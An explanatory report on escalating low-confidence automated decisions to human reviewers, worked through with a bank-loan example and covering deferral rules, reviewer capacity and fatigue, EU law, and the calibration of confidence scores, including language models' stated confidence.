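# Escalating uncertain decisions to humans: whether it reduces harm, and how people judge under time pressure

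## What escalation to a human is meant to do

In escalation, which computer scientists also call deferral, an automated system decides the cases it can decide with confidence and passes the rest to a person. Banks do this with loan applications, online platforms with suspected fake accounts, and hospitals with scans. An automated car does something similar when it signals the driver to take the wheel. All of these arrangements assume that a person will do better than the machine on the hard cases.

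Suppose someone who moved to the country a year ago asks a bank for a loan to buy a van, which the seller will hold until Friday. The bank's software predicts a default, which would mean a refusal, and gives a confidence score of 60%, its estimate of the probability that its answer is right. The bank lets the software decide alone only at 80% or above, so the application joins a queue. A loan officer opens it on Thursday afternoon, with thirty more files waiting. The officer sees the provisional refusal and the applicant's papers, perhaps calls the employer, and approves or declines the loan.

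The bank can prevent or cause harm at every step of this process. Escalation can catch only mistakes that come with a low score, so nobody would have checked if the software had been wrong at 95%. If the bank raises the threshold to 90%, more mistakes reach the officer, who then has less time for each file. Waiting in the queue also takes time, and an approval on Saturday would be too late to help the applicant. A refusal at the top of the screen may make the officer more likely to refuse, while a payslip that the software never processed may make the officer more likely to approve. An officer whose manager queries every departure from the software has less power to act than the job description suggests. Finally, the record of the decision affects who takes the blame if the loan goes bad and, where the bank retrains its software on officers' decisions, how the next version behaves.

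*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing human oversight, divides the overseer's work into monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding whether to intervene, and intervening. In its hospital example, a radiologist does all four, noticing a wrong output, judging it a danger to the patient, deciding to override it and changing the report. Under escalation, the software does most of the monitoring, so the same system whose answers are in doubt also determines when a person checks them.

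### Terms

Coverage is the share of cases the system decides itself. If the bank receives 1,000 applications and the software decides 900, coverage is 90% and the officers get 100.

Whether those are the right 100 depends on the confidence score, which can be judged on both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination, in the statistical sense, is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, even if the stated numbers are inaccurate. Software that gave every application 90% confidence and was right on nine in ten would have perfect calibration but no discrimination, and the bank could not use its scores to choose files for the officers. If the software instead gave 99% to all its right answers and 97% to all its wrong ones, it would be badly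 calibrated, but the bank could send the officers exactly the wrong answers by moving the threshold to 98%.

Complementarity means that the person and the machine together do better than either alone. This is a demanding standard, since a pair can easily do better than its weaker member but worse than its stronger one. Overreliance is accepting a machine's answer when it is wrong. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other available evidence, but a tired officer may also approve a wrong refusal without particularly trusting the software. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many similar approval requests.

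The decision window runs from the moment a case reaches a person to the moment when a decision no longer helps, which is about a day for the van. Time pressure is a limit on decision time that the person feels is too short for their usual way of deciding. The officer has a day for this file but may still feel hurried because thirty more are waiting. In an automated vehicle, the window can shrink to seconds, and the signal that the driver must resume control is called a takeover request.

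### Escalation and its neighbours

People use "human in the loop" to mean escalation and several other things. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three separate traditions: aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses become training data. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object that the phrase now implies safety that today's dominant systems lack. Asking which cases the person sees, and what happens if the person does nothing, is more informative than using the phrase.

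| Arrangement | Cases the person sees | If the person does nothing | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Those the system passes on | No decision, or a preset default | An officer decides applications scored below 80% |
| Approval of every action | All | Nothing goes ahead | An officer signs off each of the software's decisions |
| Human decision with machine advice | All | No decision | An officer decides each application with the software's prediction on screen |
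| Power to override afterwards | Those that someone picks out or complains about | The machine's decision stands | An officer can reverse a refusal on appeal |

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human involvement, counts a mandatory sign-off as "in the loop", however routine, because the output cannot take effect without it. A person who can veto or change a process that would otherwise finish without them is "on the loop". If a bank's software sends a tenth of applications to an officer for a decision, the officer is in the loop for those and absent from the rest. Suppose the bank then adds a rule that the software's refusal takes effect on Friday for any file the officer hasn't opened. The officer's job looks the same, but the officer can now only veto the refusal before the deadline.

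*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of each decision as the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and one that turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. The literature review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) likewise finds that heavy reliance on experts does not scale, and calls for "selective human oversight". It leaves open when to call on a person, which cases should come first and who should review them. Escalation by confidence score determines when to call on a person, but its reliability depends on the quality of the score.

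Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify the arrangements more abstractly. They use the oracle machine from computability theory, a program that can pause to query an outside source, the oracle, and then use its answers. Here the human is the oracle. In "trivial monitoring", the human can only halt the program. In "endpoint action", the program sends the human one query at the end and the answer is the output, as with the loan officer. In "involved interaction", the program sends many queries, and each answer can change what it computes next.

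Chiodo and colleagues also note that the usual design patterns, including the one in which people perform the tasks a machine cannot do reliably, provide for correcting a task but not for abandoning it, so the human must be as capable as the machine at the task itself. The officer would have to produce a better assessment, not just recognise that one looks wrong.

### Compared with what?

Escalation can reduce harm only relative to an alternative, which could be the machine deciding alone, a person deciding alone, a second machine, or no action.

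The following results for the bank's 100 escalated applications are invented. The software alone would get 60 right, and lending to none of the applicants would be right in 45 cases. An officer who sees the software's provisional answer gets 68 right, so escalation prevents eight mistakes. An officer who reads the same files without that answer gets 72 right, and a second program with access to the applicants' bank statements gets 75. Escalation therefore reduced the bank's errors, but the bank chose the worse of two ways to use an officer, and the second program would have done better than either.

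If ten of the officer's 68 correct answers are approvals delayed until after the seller has let the van go, only 58 useful decisions remain, two fewer than the software would have made at once.

Research on people working with algorithms has the same ambiguity. Ben Green reviewed it in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and found that advice from an algorithm can make people more accurate, but that people are usually wrong when they override it. The pairing can therefore look better than the person alone but worse than the algorithm alone. This means the evidence may support giving people an algorithm's advice without supporting the use of people to oversee an algorithm.

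"No action" needs particular care because its effect depends on the case. For the van buyer, it amounts to a refusal. For a program about to delete files, it is usually the safe choice, and for a car approaching an obstacle, it may lead to a crash.

Error counts also omit how much harm each error does and how much of the officer's time escalation takes. A wrong refusal hurts the applicant and a wrong approval hurts the bank (and sometimes the applicant, later), so two systems with equal error counts can do very unequal harm. Escalation also takes the officer away from other work, so it is worthwhile only when the officer's advantage over the system on the escalated cases outweighs the burden of asking.

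The work of reviewing can itself be poor. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Four small workshops cannot show how common that reaction is, and the participants were checking everything instead of a selection. Still, a bank that sets its threshold too high would put its officers in a similar position.

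### The arguments for and against

The practical argument for escalation is that people have information the software lacks and can handle cases nobody foresaw. Faas and colleagues describe the human as a fallback when a system fails. Green, though a critic, describes the same reasoning behind policies that protect human discretion, which is that an official can consider circumstances a general rule leaves out. The loan officer may see that an applicant's credit history is short because of a recent move and is therefore weak evidence about reliability. This reasoning suits escalation well if low scores pick out the unusual cases, but an unfamiliar case that the software gives a high score never reaches the officer.

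The other main argument is accountability. According to *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), a human in the loop assures the public that somebody would bear the consequences of a mistake and so has a reason to prevent it. The essay also warns against assuming that an expert in the loop solves the problem of regulation.

Green surveyed 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people mostly cannot do the oversight that the policies expect of them. Second, because the policies assume that they can, oversight makes faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable and shifts the blame for failures to front-line staff. Green argues that an agency should instead have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm.

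The first flaw Green describes may not fully apply to escalation, because the evidence for it comes largely from studies of people who see a machine's advice and may depart from it. An officer who decides an escalated file without seeing the provisional refusal has a different task, and may do better or worse at it. The second flaw is almost unchanged, because a bank can point to its officers when anyone questions the software, even though the officers never see nine-tenths of the decisions.

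The accountability argument looks weakest on the question of blame. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin uses the term "liability sponge" for an operator who absorbs responsibility for a system's faults. Htin gives the example of social workers who use predictive software. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing bias if they follow it and it discriminates. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, while the company reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Accountability gives someone a reason to prevent mistakes only if that person can prevent them. The officer at the bank did not choose the threshold, the length of the queue or the layout of the screen.

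Chiodo and colleagues support putting a human in the loop only under certain conditions. They want designers to plan the human's part from the start, match expectations to what the person can do, and aim for more than a power to halt the process. A bad arrangement, they argue, may do as much harm as none, because the person relies on the machine while its designers rely on the person. They favour involved interaction, which lets the person see more of how the machine reached its output. But they concede that the more often human and machine exchange answers, the harder it becomes to say whose contribution caused a failure. When the human makes only a single decision at the end, blame is easy to assign, but the reasons for the machine's output stay hidden. They drew their list of ways these arrangements fail from ethics consultations with start-ups between 2020 and 2022, then checked it against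 the literature. Designers can use the list to identify possible failures, but not to estimate how often each one happens.

### What EU law requires

Two European provisions are directly relevant to the loan officer. The first is Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, including those that assess credit. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. The article does not require a system to pass its uncertain cases to anyone.

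Knowing about a bias gives people little protection if the queue and the screen encourage it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act does too little about design and context as causes because it concentrates on the companies that supply the systems. Fink, who wrote a commentary on Article 14, warns in an interview described by Universiteit Leiden (2026) that a human in the loop should not become an excuse to relax other safeguards.

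As of December 2026, Article 14 is law, but its duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the duties will apply from August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

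Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the person expressly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law authorises it. Even then, the organisation must provide safeguards, which may include a right to obtain human intervention.

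The EU's member states agreed their position on amending the GDPR on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026), and will next negotiate with the European Parliament. An earlier proposal would have weakened Article 22, but the campaign group EDRi found in *The Digital Omnibus* that it had been dropped from a draft compromise among the member states. The existing article remains in force until the talks produce a law.

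When the bank escalates 100 applications, the software still decides the other 900 alone, so the bank needs one of the three exceptions for every refusal among them. Article 22 may still apply even to the 100 that the officer signs. Chiodo and colleagues point to a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, in which the courts treated the decision as automated despite a weak human step at the end of the process.

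## When escalation should work in theory

Suppose the bank receives 10,000 loan applications a week. The software decides 9,000 of them alone and gets 98% right, which leaves 180 errors. On the other 1,000 it would be right only 60% of the time, so if the bank let it decide everything, it would make 400 more errors, or 580 in all. (These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.)

Officers who are right on 75% of the 1,000 escalated files make 250 errors. Adding the 180 errors on the other files, which escalation doesn't affect, the bank's total falls from 580 to 430. If the officers are right on only 55%, they make 450 errors, and the total rises from 580 to 630. If the software's accuracy on the escalated files is *m* and the officers' accuracy is *h*, escalation prevents 1,000 × (*h* − *m*) errors. It breaks even when *h* equals *m*, which here is 60%.

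Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether escalation reduces errors. Officers who are right on 75% of the escalated files prevent 150 errors a week, even though the software is right on 94.2% of all applications. Officers who get 90% of ordinary applications right would still add errors if they got only 55% of the escalated ones right.

### Chow's rule

The break-even calculation takes the threshold as given. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out where to put it, for pattern-recognition systems that could decline to answer. A classifier is software that sorts cases into classes, such as "will repay" and "will default", and gives each class a probability. Let *p* be the highest of these probabilities. A wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and escalation costs a fixed amount *d*. If the software answers with the likeliest class, the expected cost is 1 − *p*, the chance of being wrong.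 Escalation is cheaper when *d* is less than 1 − *p*, so the rule is to escalate when

*p* < 1 − *d*.

In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020), escalating a case costs 0.2 times as much as an error. The software should then answer only when its highest probability is above 80%, whether that probability is 88% or 96%. The bank's 80% threshold is therefore right if passing a file to an officer costs a fifth as much as an error. With two classes, the highest probability cannot fall below 50%, so the bank should never escalate if escalation costs more than half as much as an error.

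The rule applies to each case separately, so it also applies to any files a bank adds by escalating more. Suppose the bank raises the threshold to 90%, which sends the officers another 1,000 files that the software would have judged correctly 85% of the time. Officers who are right on 75% of them make 250 errors where the software would have made 150, so the bank's total rises from 430 to 530. That is still below the 580 errors the software would make alone. A bank that compared its results only with that figure would conclude that escalation was working and miss that it had lost two-thirds of the benefit.

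Chow's rule also assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when they are wrong, as they are in a miscalibrated system, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and escalations. The paper proposes using a separate threshold for each class. The bank could, for instance, require more confidence for a predicted repayment than for a predicted default.

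### The learning-to-defer rule

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every escalation, whoever receives the case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced that fixed penalty with the expected error of the person who will decide the case, and called the approach learning to defer. They proved that the fixed-penalty version is the special case in which the person's expected error is the same on every case. Their example is software that looks for melanoma and is unreliable on tumours without pigment. Chow's rule would send those patients to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising such tumours, the software should answer despite its low confidence. By the same reasoning, if the doctor's decisions are biased against some group, the software should pass on fewer of that group's cases.

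Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the exact rule. Let *p*(*x*) be the software's chance of being right on case *x*, and *h*(*x*) the person's. The expected error is 1 − *p*(*x*) if the software answers and 1 − *h*(*x*) if the person does, so the best policy is to escalate when

*h*(*x*) ≥ *p*(*x*).

If consulting the person also costs *c*(*x*), the condition becomes *h*(*x*) − *c*(*x*) ≥ *p*(*x*). If the person is never wrong and always costs the same to consult, the condition reduces to Chow's rule.

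Whether a fixed threshold is correct therefore depends on how accurate the reviewers are and how much their reviews cost. The bank's 80% is correct if officers are right on 80% of every kind of file and their time is free, or if they are right on 85% and each review costs a twentieth as much as an error. If officers are right on 75% and the review cost is the same, the threshold should be 70%.

A single threshold can also group together very different cases. Suppose half of the 1,000 escalated files come from recent immigrants with short credit histories. Officers are right on 90% of these, because they can call an employer, and the software is right on 50%. On the other 500, officers are right on 60% and the software on 70%. The averages across all 1,000 are still 75% for officers and 60% for the software. If the bank escalates only the first 500, the officers make 50 errors and the software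 makes 150 on the rest. Total weekly errors fall from 430 to 380, and the officers review half as many files.

Even the weaker officers, who are right on 55% of files overall, could help in this way. If they are right on 70% of the immigrants' files and 40% of the others, escalating only the immigrants' files brings the total to 480, compared with 630 when officers handle all 1,000. Under the rule, the software should also escalate a file it scores at 82% if officers are right on 95% of files like it.

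The bank can apply the rule without knowing what the officer will find out on the phone. In Mozannar and Sontag's formulation, *h*(*x*) is how often the person is right among cases that look the same to the software, so it already reflects any private information the person has. The bank can estimate it using only a record of how often people with access to that information were right.

Mozannar and Sontag also argue for training the classifier and the escalation rule together. A simple model fitted to every case may fit none of them well, but if it can leave some cases to a person, it can specialise in the rest. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that such a model will do worst on the cases it was meant to pass on, so the system breaks down when people are absent. That objection seems decisive for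 a bank, where staff are sometimes sick or too busy to take the cases.

### Unequal errors and late answers

So far every error has cost the same. Suppose instead that a wrong approval costs the bank five times as much as a wrong refusal. Say the software's 400 errors on the escalated files are 320 wrong refusals and 80 wrong approvals. In units of one wrong refusal, they cost 320 + (5 × 80), or 720. The officers make only 250 errors, but they are more inclined to lend, and 140 of their errors are wrong approvals. Their errors cost 110 + (5 × 140), or 810, which is more than the software's even though the officers are more accurate.

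Unequal costs also change which files should go to an officer. Let *r* be the probability that an applicant will repay. An automatic refusal has an expected cost of *r*, and an automatic approval 5 × (1 − *r*). If escalation costs 0.5, the software should refuse when *r* is below 50%, approve when it is above 90% and escalate everything in between. With equal costs and Chow's *d* of 0.2, the escalated range would be 20% to 80%.

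Alves and colleagues use a much steeper cost ratio in their study of fraud detection. They simulate analysts reviewing bank account applications that a model has flagged, and in their main setting a missed fraud costs about 17.5 times as much as rejecting an honest applicant. In one scenario, the simulated analysts are right on 73% of the alerts. Accepting every flagged application would be right on 89%, since most alerts are false. But it would miss all 11.3 frauds per 100 alerts, while the analysts' mistakes cost the equivalent of 3.3 missed frauds. An evaluation based only on accuracy would therefore favor accepting every flagged application, even though that policy costs more.

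Delay can reduce the benefit of escalation in two ways. The first is that waiting may do gradual harm. If officers are 15 points more accurate than the software, escalation is still worthwhile as long as reviewing and waiting together are no worse than 0.15 of an error per file. The second is that the decision window may close before the officer answers, as it does for the van, so that the default takes effect. Suppose the default is refusal, which was right in 45% of escalated cases in the earlier example, and officers reach a share *u* of the files too late. If they are right on 75% of the files they reach in time, the accuracy of escalation is 0.75 × (1 − *u*) + 0.45 × *u*. This stays above the software's 60% as long as fewer than half the files are late. For officers who are right on 65%, the limit is a quarter. Both limits assume that the late files are typical of the rest, and they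 are too generous if urgent cases are the ones that expire.

### What the rules assume about people

All of these results treat the officers' accuracy as a known and constant number, which requires four things to be true.

The bank has to know this number, but it can only see whether approved applicants repay and never learns whether those it refused would have. Even when the right answer eventually becomes known, most methods for deferring to several people also need every reviewer's answer on every training case, and a real workplace usually has only one answer per case, according to Alves and colleagues.

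Officers' accuracy has to be measured in experiments on escalated cases. A random sample of applications would contain mostly easy files, and scoring 90% on that sample is little evidence that officers exceed 60% on the hard ones. Conversely, Lykouris (2024) points out in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* that human moderators see only the posts an algorithm has filtered, so the data they produce are a skewed sample for improving the algorithm.

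Officers' accuracy also has to stay the same throughout the day, regardless of which files arrive or how many. An officer who sees only doubtful applications may become more suspicious than one who sees a normal mix, and an officer with sixty files may read each one less carefully than an officer with thirty. If so, changing the threshold also changes the accuracy that the bank used to choose it.

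### When more files arrive than officers can read

The simplest limit on escalation is reviewer time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of items that need review, *L* is the reviewer time each item takes at the required depth, and *C* is the reviewer time available. Suppose the bank has five officers who each spend 40 hours a week on escalated files, and a proper review takes ten minutes. Together they have 12,000 minutes a week, so they can review 1,200 files, which is enough for the 1,000 that arrive.

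Then a competitor closes and applications rise by half. The software still escalates a tenth of them, so 1,500 files arrive each week. If the officers keep spending ten minutes on each file, the queue grows by 300 a week. After four weeks it holds 1,200 files, and a new one waits a week, by which time another buyer has bought the van. When applications return to normal, the officers can clear only 200 files a week from the backlog, so it takes six weeks to clear. If they instead review all 1,500 files each week during the surge, they have eight minutes for each.

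| Files escalated per week | Minutes per file if officers clear them all | Weekly growth of the queue at ten minutes per file | Wait for a new file after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | None | Short |
| 1,500 | 8 | 300 | 1 week |
| 2,000 | 6 | 800 | 2.7 weeks |
| 2,400 | 5 | 1,200 | 4 weeks |

During the surge, a longer queue makes more answers miss the decision window, while shorter reviews may lower the officers' accuracy below 60%, which would make escalation harmful. Naito cites evidence that less review time led to worse decisions in patent offices. When a promotion reduced the hours an examiner had for each application, the examiner searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

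Queues also form before the limit is reached, because files arrive unevenly, and delays grow sharply as a reviewer nears full capacity. For a single reviewer with random arrivals and random review times, the standard formula for the average time from arrival to decision is 1 / (*μ* − *λ*), where *μ* is how many files the reviewer can finish per hour and *λ* is how many arrive per hour. An officer who can finish six files an hour and receives five returns a file an average of one hour after it arrives. At 5.5 arrivals an hour, the average is two hours, and at 5.9 it is ten.

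Naito shows that if the review load grows by a constant percentage each year while capacity grows by a constant amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity, however large the initial margin. At 30% growth a year, a bank that receives 1,000 files and can review 1,200 would run out of capacity in about eight months, and doubling its staff would delay this by another 2.6 years. Naito describes the constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions and limits the argument to settings where anyone can submit, such as patent offices and courts. A bank that takes applications online fits that description better than a hospital department with a stable number of patients.

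If the officers cannot read everything, the bank can escalate less. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) study how the escalation threshold should change with the length of the queue. Their central idea is that escalating a file also delays every file behind it, and that this delay should count as a cost of escalating. They call this cost the shadow price of capacity, and it rises with the backlog. The bank should escalate only when the expected cost of letting the software decide exceeds the cost of the review plus the shadow price. Suppose officers are right on 75% of files of every kind. If the review and the delay together cost the equivalent of 0.05 errors, the bank should escalate files scored below 70%. If a longer queue raises that figure to 0.15, the cut-off drops to 60%.

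Wang and Rachev also consider software that becomes less reliable, for example because a new kind of applicant appears. The bank should then escalate more cases and accept a longer queue. But a long queue is a reason to escalate less, and the software can become less reliable when the queue is already long. Wang and Rachev prove that beyond a certain combination of arrivals and unreliability, no policy can meet a safety standard without the queue growing indefinitely. Their model assigns a fixed cost to each review and has no term for human error, so a backlog delays decisions without making them worse. If hurried officers also make more mistakes, the real limit must be reached sooner.

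Reviewers may check least when the system is busiest, even if they are not tired or careless. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people who check AI-written drafts and choose how much effort to spend on each. Below a certain perceived risk of error, it is best not to check at all. When a queue builds up, each minute of checking delays all the other tasks, so the cut-off rises and it makes sense to spend less time on the drafts above it too.

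A shortage of time also changes which files should come first. Suppose an officer can review only one of two files. The software is 55% sure of the first, and the officer would be right on 60% of such files. It is 70% sure of the second, and the officer would be right on 90%. A queue that puts the least certain files first would start with the first file, but the officer would improve the chance of a correct decision by only 5 percentage points there, compared with 20 on the second. Alves and colleagues apply this idea by limiting how many cases each reviewer can take in a batch, such as a day's work, and searching for the assignment that produces the most correct decisions, weighted by the seriousness of errors. Without such limits, the learning-to-defer rule would send every case to one reviewer if that person outperformed everyone else. Their method reduced weighted errors by an average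 of 8.4% compared with existing methods, in tests that used synthetic applications and teams of nine synthetic analysts.

### Reviewers whose accuracy changes

Two papers from 2026 drop the assumption that human accuracy is fixed. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, April 2026) describes a system that counts the cases a person has handled in a session to predict their accuracy. Accuracy first rises as the person warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. In one of the paper's examples, it starts at 80%, peaks at 95% early in the session and eventually sinks towards 50%.

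This changes the rule itself as well as one of its inputs. Under the learning-to-defer rule, the bank can consider each file separately. But if every file tires the officer a little, escalating one makes later decisions worse. Suppose each escalation lowers the officer's accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point on each of the next fifty files. That adds 0.05 expected errors, so a file is worth escalating only if the officer is at least five percentage points more likely than the software to judge it correctly. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a policy over whole sessions, with upper and lower limits on how many cases the person receives.

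They compared it with four earlier methods on four sets of images, scoring each method by its average accuracy across different levels of coverage. The new policy beat the best of these by 0.8 points when the person barely tired and every method was trained on that person's accuracy curve. The gap was 3.8 points under normal fatigue and 5.0 points when the person's accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within eighty cases. The benefit of tracking fatigue therefore depends on the amount of fatigue, which the researchers chose.

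All the human answers in these tests were simulated, including those in a section that the paper presents as a real-world study. That section uses a single curve from 1997 research on mammograms, in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, to generate answers about slides of colon tissue. The simulation assumes that every case is equally tiring and that people don't recover within a session, so it can't be used to estimate the benefit of breaks.

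Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, let the person's chance of being right, *h*ₜ(*x*), depend on the time as well as the case. Their rule is to escalate when *h*ₜ(*x*) ≥ *p*(*x*). They use a neural network, rather than a fixed fatigue curve, to estimate the person's current reliability from patterns in past sessions and from whether recent answers were correct. The estimate can therefore also rise when someone improves, for example after lunch.

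Mou and colleagues have better evidence that the problem exists. They cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of healthy scans in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. In records of people labelling small photographs, they also found nine annotators who had passed the official attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of a session.

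Most of their tests of the method use simulated people. For chest X-rays, they took a radiologist's weekly pattern from a fatigue study and exaggerated it so that differences between methods would show. For hate speech, they invented the accuracy curves. The photograph test comes closest to real behaviour. They first simulated three annotators from their real accuracy curves, and the new method made the whole system 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points more accurate than a version that ignored time. When they replaced the simulated answers with the 200 each annotator had really given, in the original order, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. The last gain is too small to distinguish from chance with so few answers.

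This replay is the only result in either paper based on real people's decisions. It shows only that the annotators' accuracy changed in ways that a system could predict and use. They had labelled ordinary photographs long before the system existed, without software selecting difficult cases for them or a queue of cases waiting, so the replay cannot show whether escalation would have changed how well they judged.

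A simpler system might capture most of the gain. When Mou and colleagues withheld all feedback about recent answers, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points, because the usual course of a session was already informative. A bank that knew its officers were less accurate after four o'clock could lower the threshold then, without scoring anyone's latest decisions. Feedback was more useful when a person departed from the usual pattern, but it arrives only for escalated cases, so software that stops sending files to a tired officer gets no evidence that the officer has recovered.

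Both methods respond to a struggling reviewer by letting the software decide more. That is correct as long as the software's accuracy doesn't fall. But if a new kind of applicant caused the surge, the officers may be overworked because the software has become less reliable. Suppose their accuracy on the escalated files drops from 75% to 55% while the software's drops from 60% to 50%. The officers are still the better choice by five points, but a system that tracked only their decline, and assumed the software was still 60% accurate, would give the files to the software.

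## Studies of machine confidence and of how people use it

Every escalation rule in the previous section uses the software's chance of being right. In practice, a bank has to estimate that chance from the software's confidence score, so it needs to know how accurate the scores are.

### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, the bank can group past decisions by confidence and calculate how often the software was right in each group. Plotting accuracy against confidence gives a calibration curve. Perfect calibration produces a diagonal line, overconfidence puts points below it, and underconfidence puts them above.

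Suppose the bank checks 1,000 decisions and finds the following (the numbers are again invented).

| Confidence score | Decisions | Share that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 90% |
| 85% | 300 | 70% |
| 65% | 200 | 65% |

The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of decisions in each group:

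ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of decisions in group *b* and *N* is the total. For the bank, the ECE is (0.5 × 5) + (0.3 × 15) + (0.2 × 0), or 7 percentage points. The ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and it can change if the analyst groups the decisions differently.

The bank can recalibrate the scores so that 95% becomes 90% and 85% becomes 70%. This doesn't change the order of the files, so if the bank always escalates the fifth of files with the lowest scores, it will send officers the same 200 files as before. But if it uses Chow's rule with a threshold of 80%, it will now send 500 files instead of 200. If officers are right on 80% of the extra 300, this prevents 30 errors, because the software was right on only 70% of them.

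### Measuring discrimination

Suppose two systems each make 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and a bank escalates the 200 cases in which each system is least confident. Those cases contain 80 of system A's errors but only 30 of system B's, which is not much better than the 20 that 200 random cases would contain on average.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 200 escalated cases | 80 | 30 |
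| Errors that no reviewer sees | 20 | 70 |
| Error rate on the 800 cases the system decides | 2.5% | 8.75% |
| System's own accuracy on the escalated cases | 60% | 85% |
| Total errors with a perfect reviewer | 20 | 70 |
| Total errors with a reviewer who is right on 75% | 70 | 120 |

Even a perfect reviewer can correct only the errors that a system escalates, so system B's 70 confident errors remain. A reviewer who is right on 75% of cases reduces system A's errors but raises system B's from 100 to 120, because system B is already right on 85% of the cases it escalates.

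Calibration would not reveal this difference. Both systems would have an ECE of zero if system A assigned 60% confidence to the escalated fifth and 97.5% to everything else, and system B assigned 85% and 91.25%.

A plot of error rate against coverage shows the difference, where the error rate counts only the cases the system decides itself. Both systems have an error rate of 10% when they decide everything. At 80% coverage, system A's rate falls to 2.5% and system B's only to 8.75%. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) also measures the difference. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores are no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. With the two-level scores above, system A has an AUC of 0.83 and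 system B has 0.56.

A perfect ranking would put all 100 errors at the bottom, so that escalating a tenth of the cases would catch every one. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) analyses why real systems fall short of this. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because no score can separate two applicants who have identical files when only one of them repays. The rest comes from the limits of the model, errors in the ranking, small samples, and flaws in implementation or changes in the data. The paper proves that recalibration cannot reduce the shortfall if it preserves the order of the scores. In its experiments, temperature scaling, a common method that adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single number, improved calibration but did not change the ranking.

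To improve the ranking, the bank would need a method that can reorder the files. For example, if it found that the software was overconfident about recent immigrants and accurate about everyone else, it could recalibrate the immigrants' scores separately.

### How well language models judge their own answers

Loan software usually produces a probability as part of its calculation. To get a confidence score from a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, developers commonly either read the probability the model assigns to the text of its answer or prompt it for a number.

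An early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), used the first method and found that the largest models of the time were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. But companies often withhold these internal probabilities from customers, so much recent research tests stated confidence instead. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a stated number is just more generated text, and that a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do.

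Measurements only partly support that view. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions, following a plan registered in advance. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%. Their confidence was too high on hard sets, such as logic problems from a law school admission test, and mostly too low on easy ones, such as science trivia.

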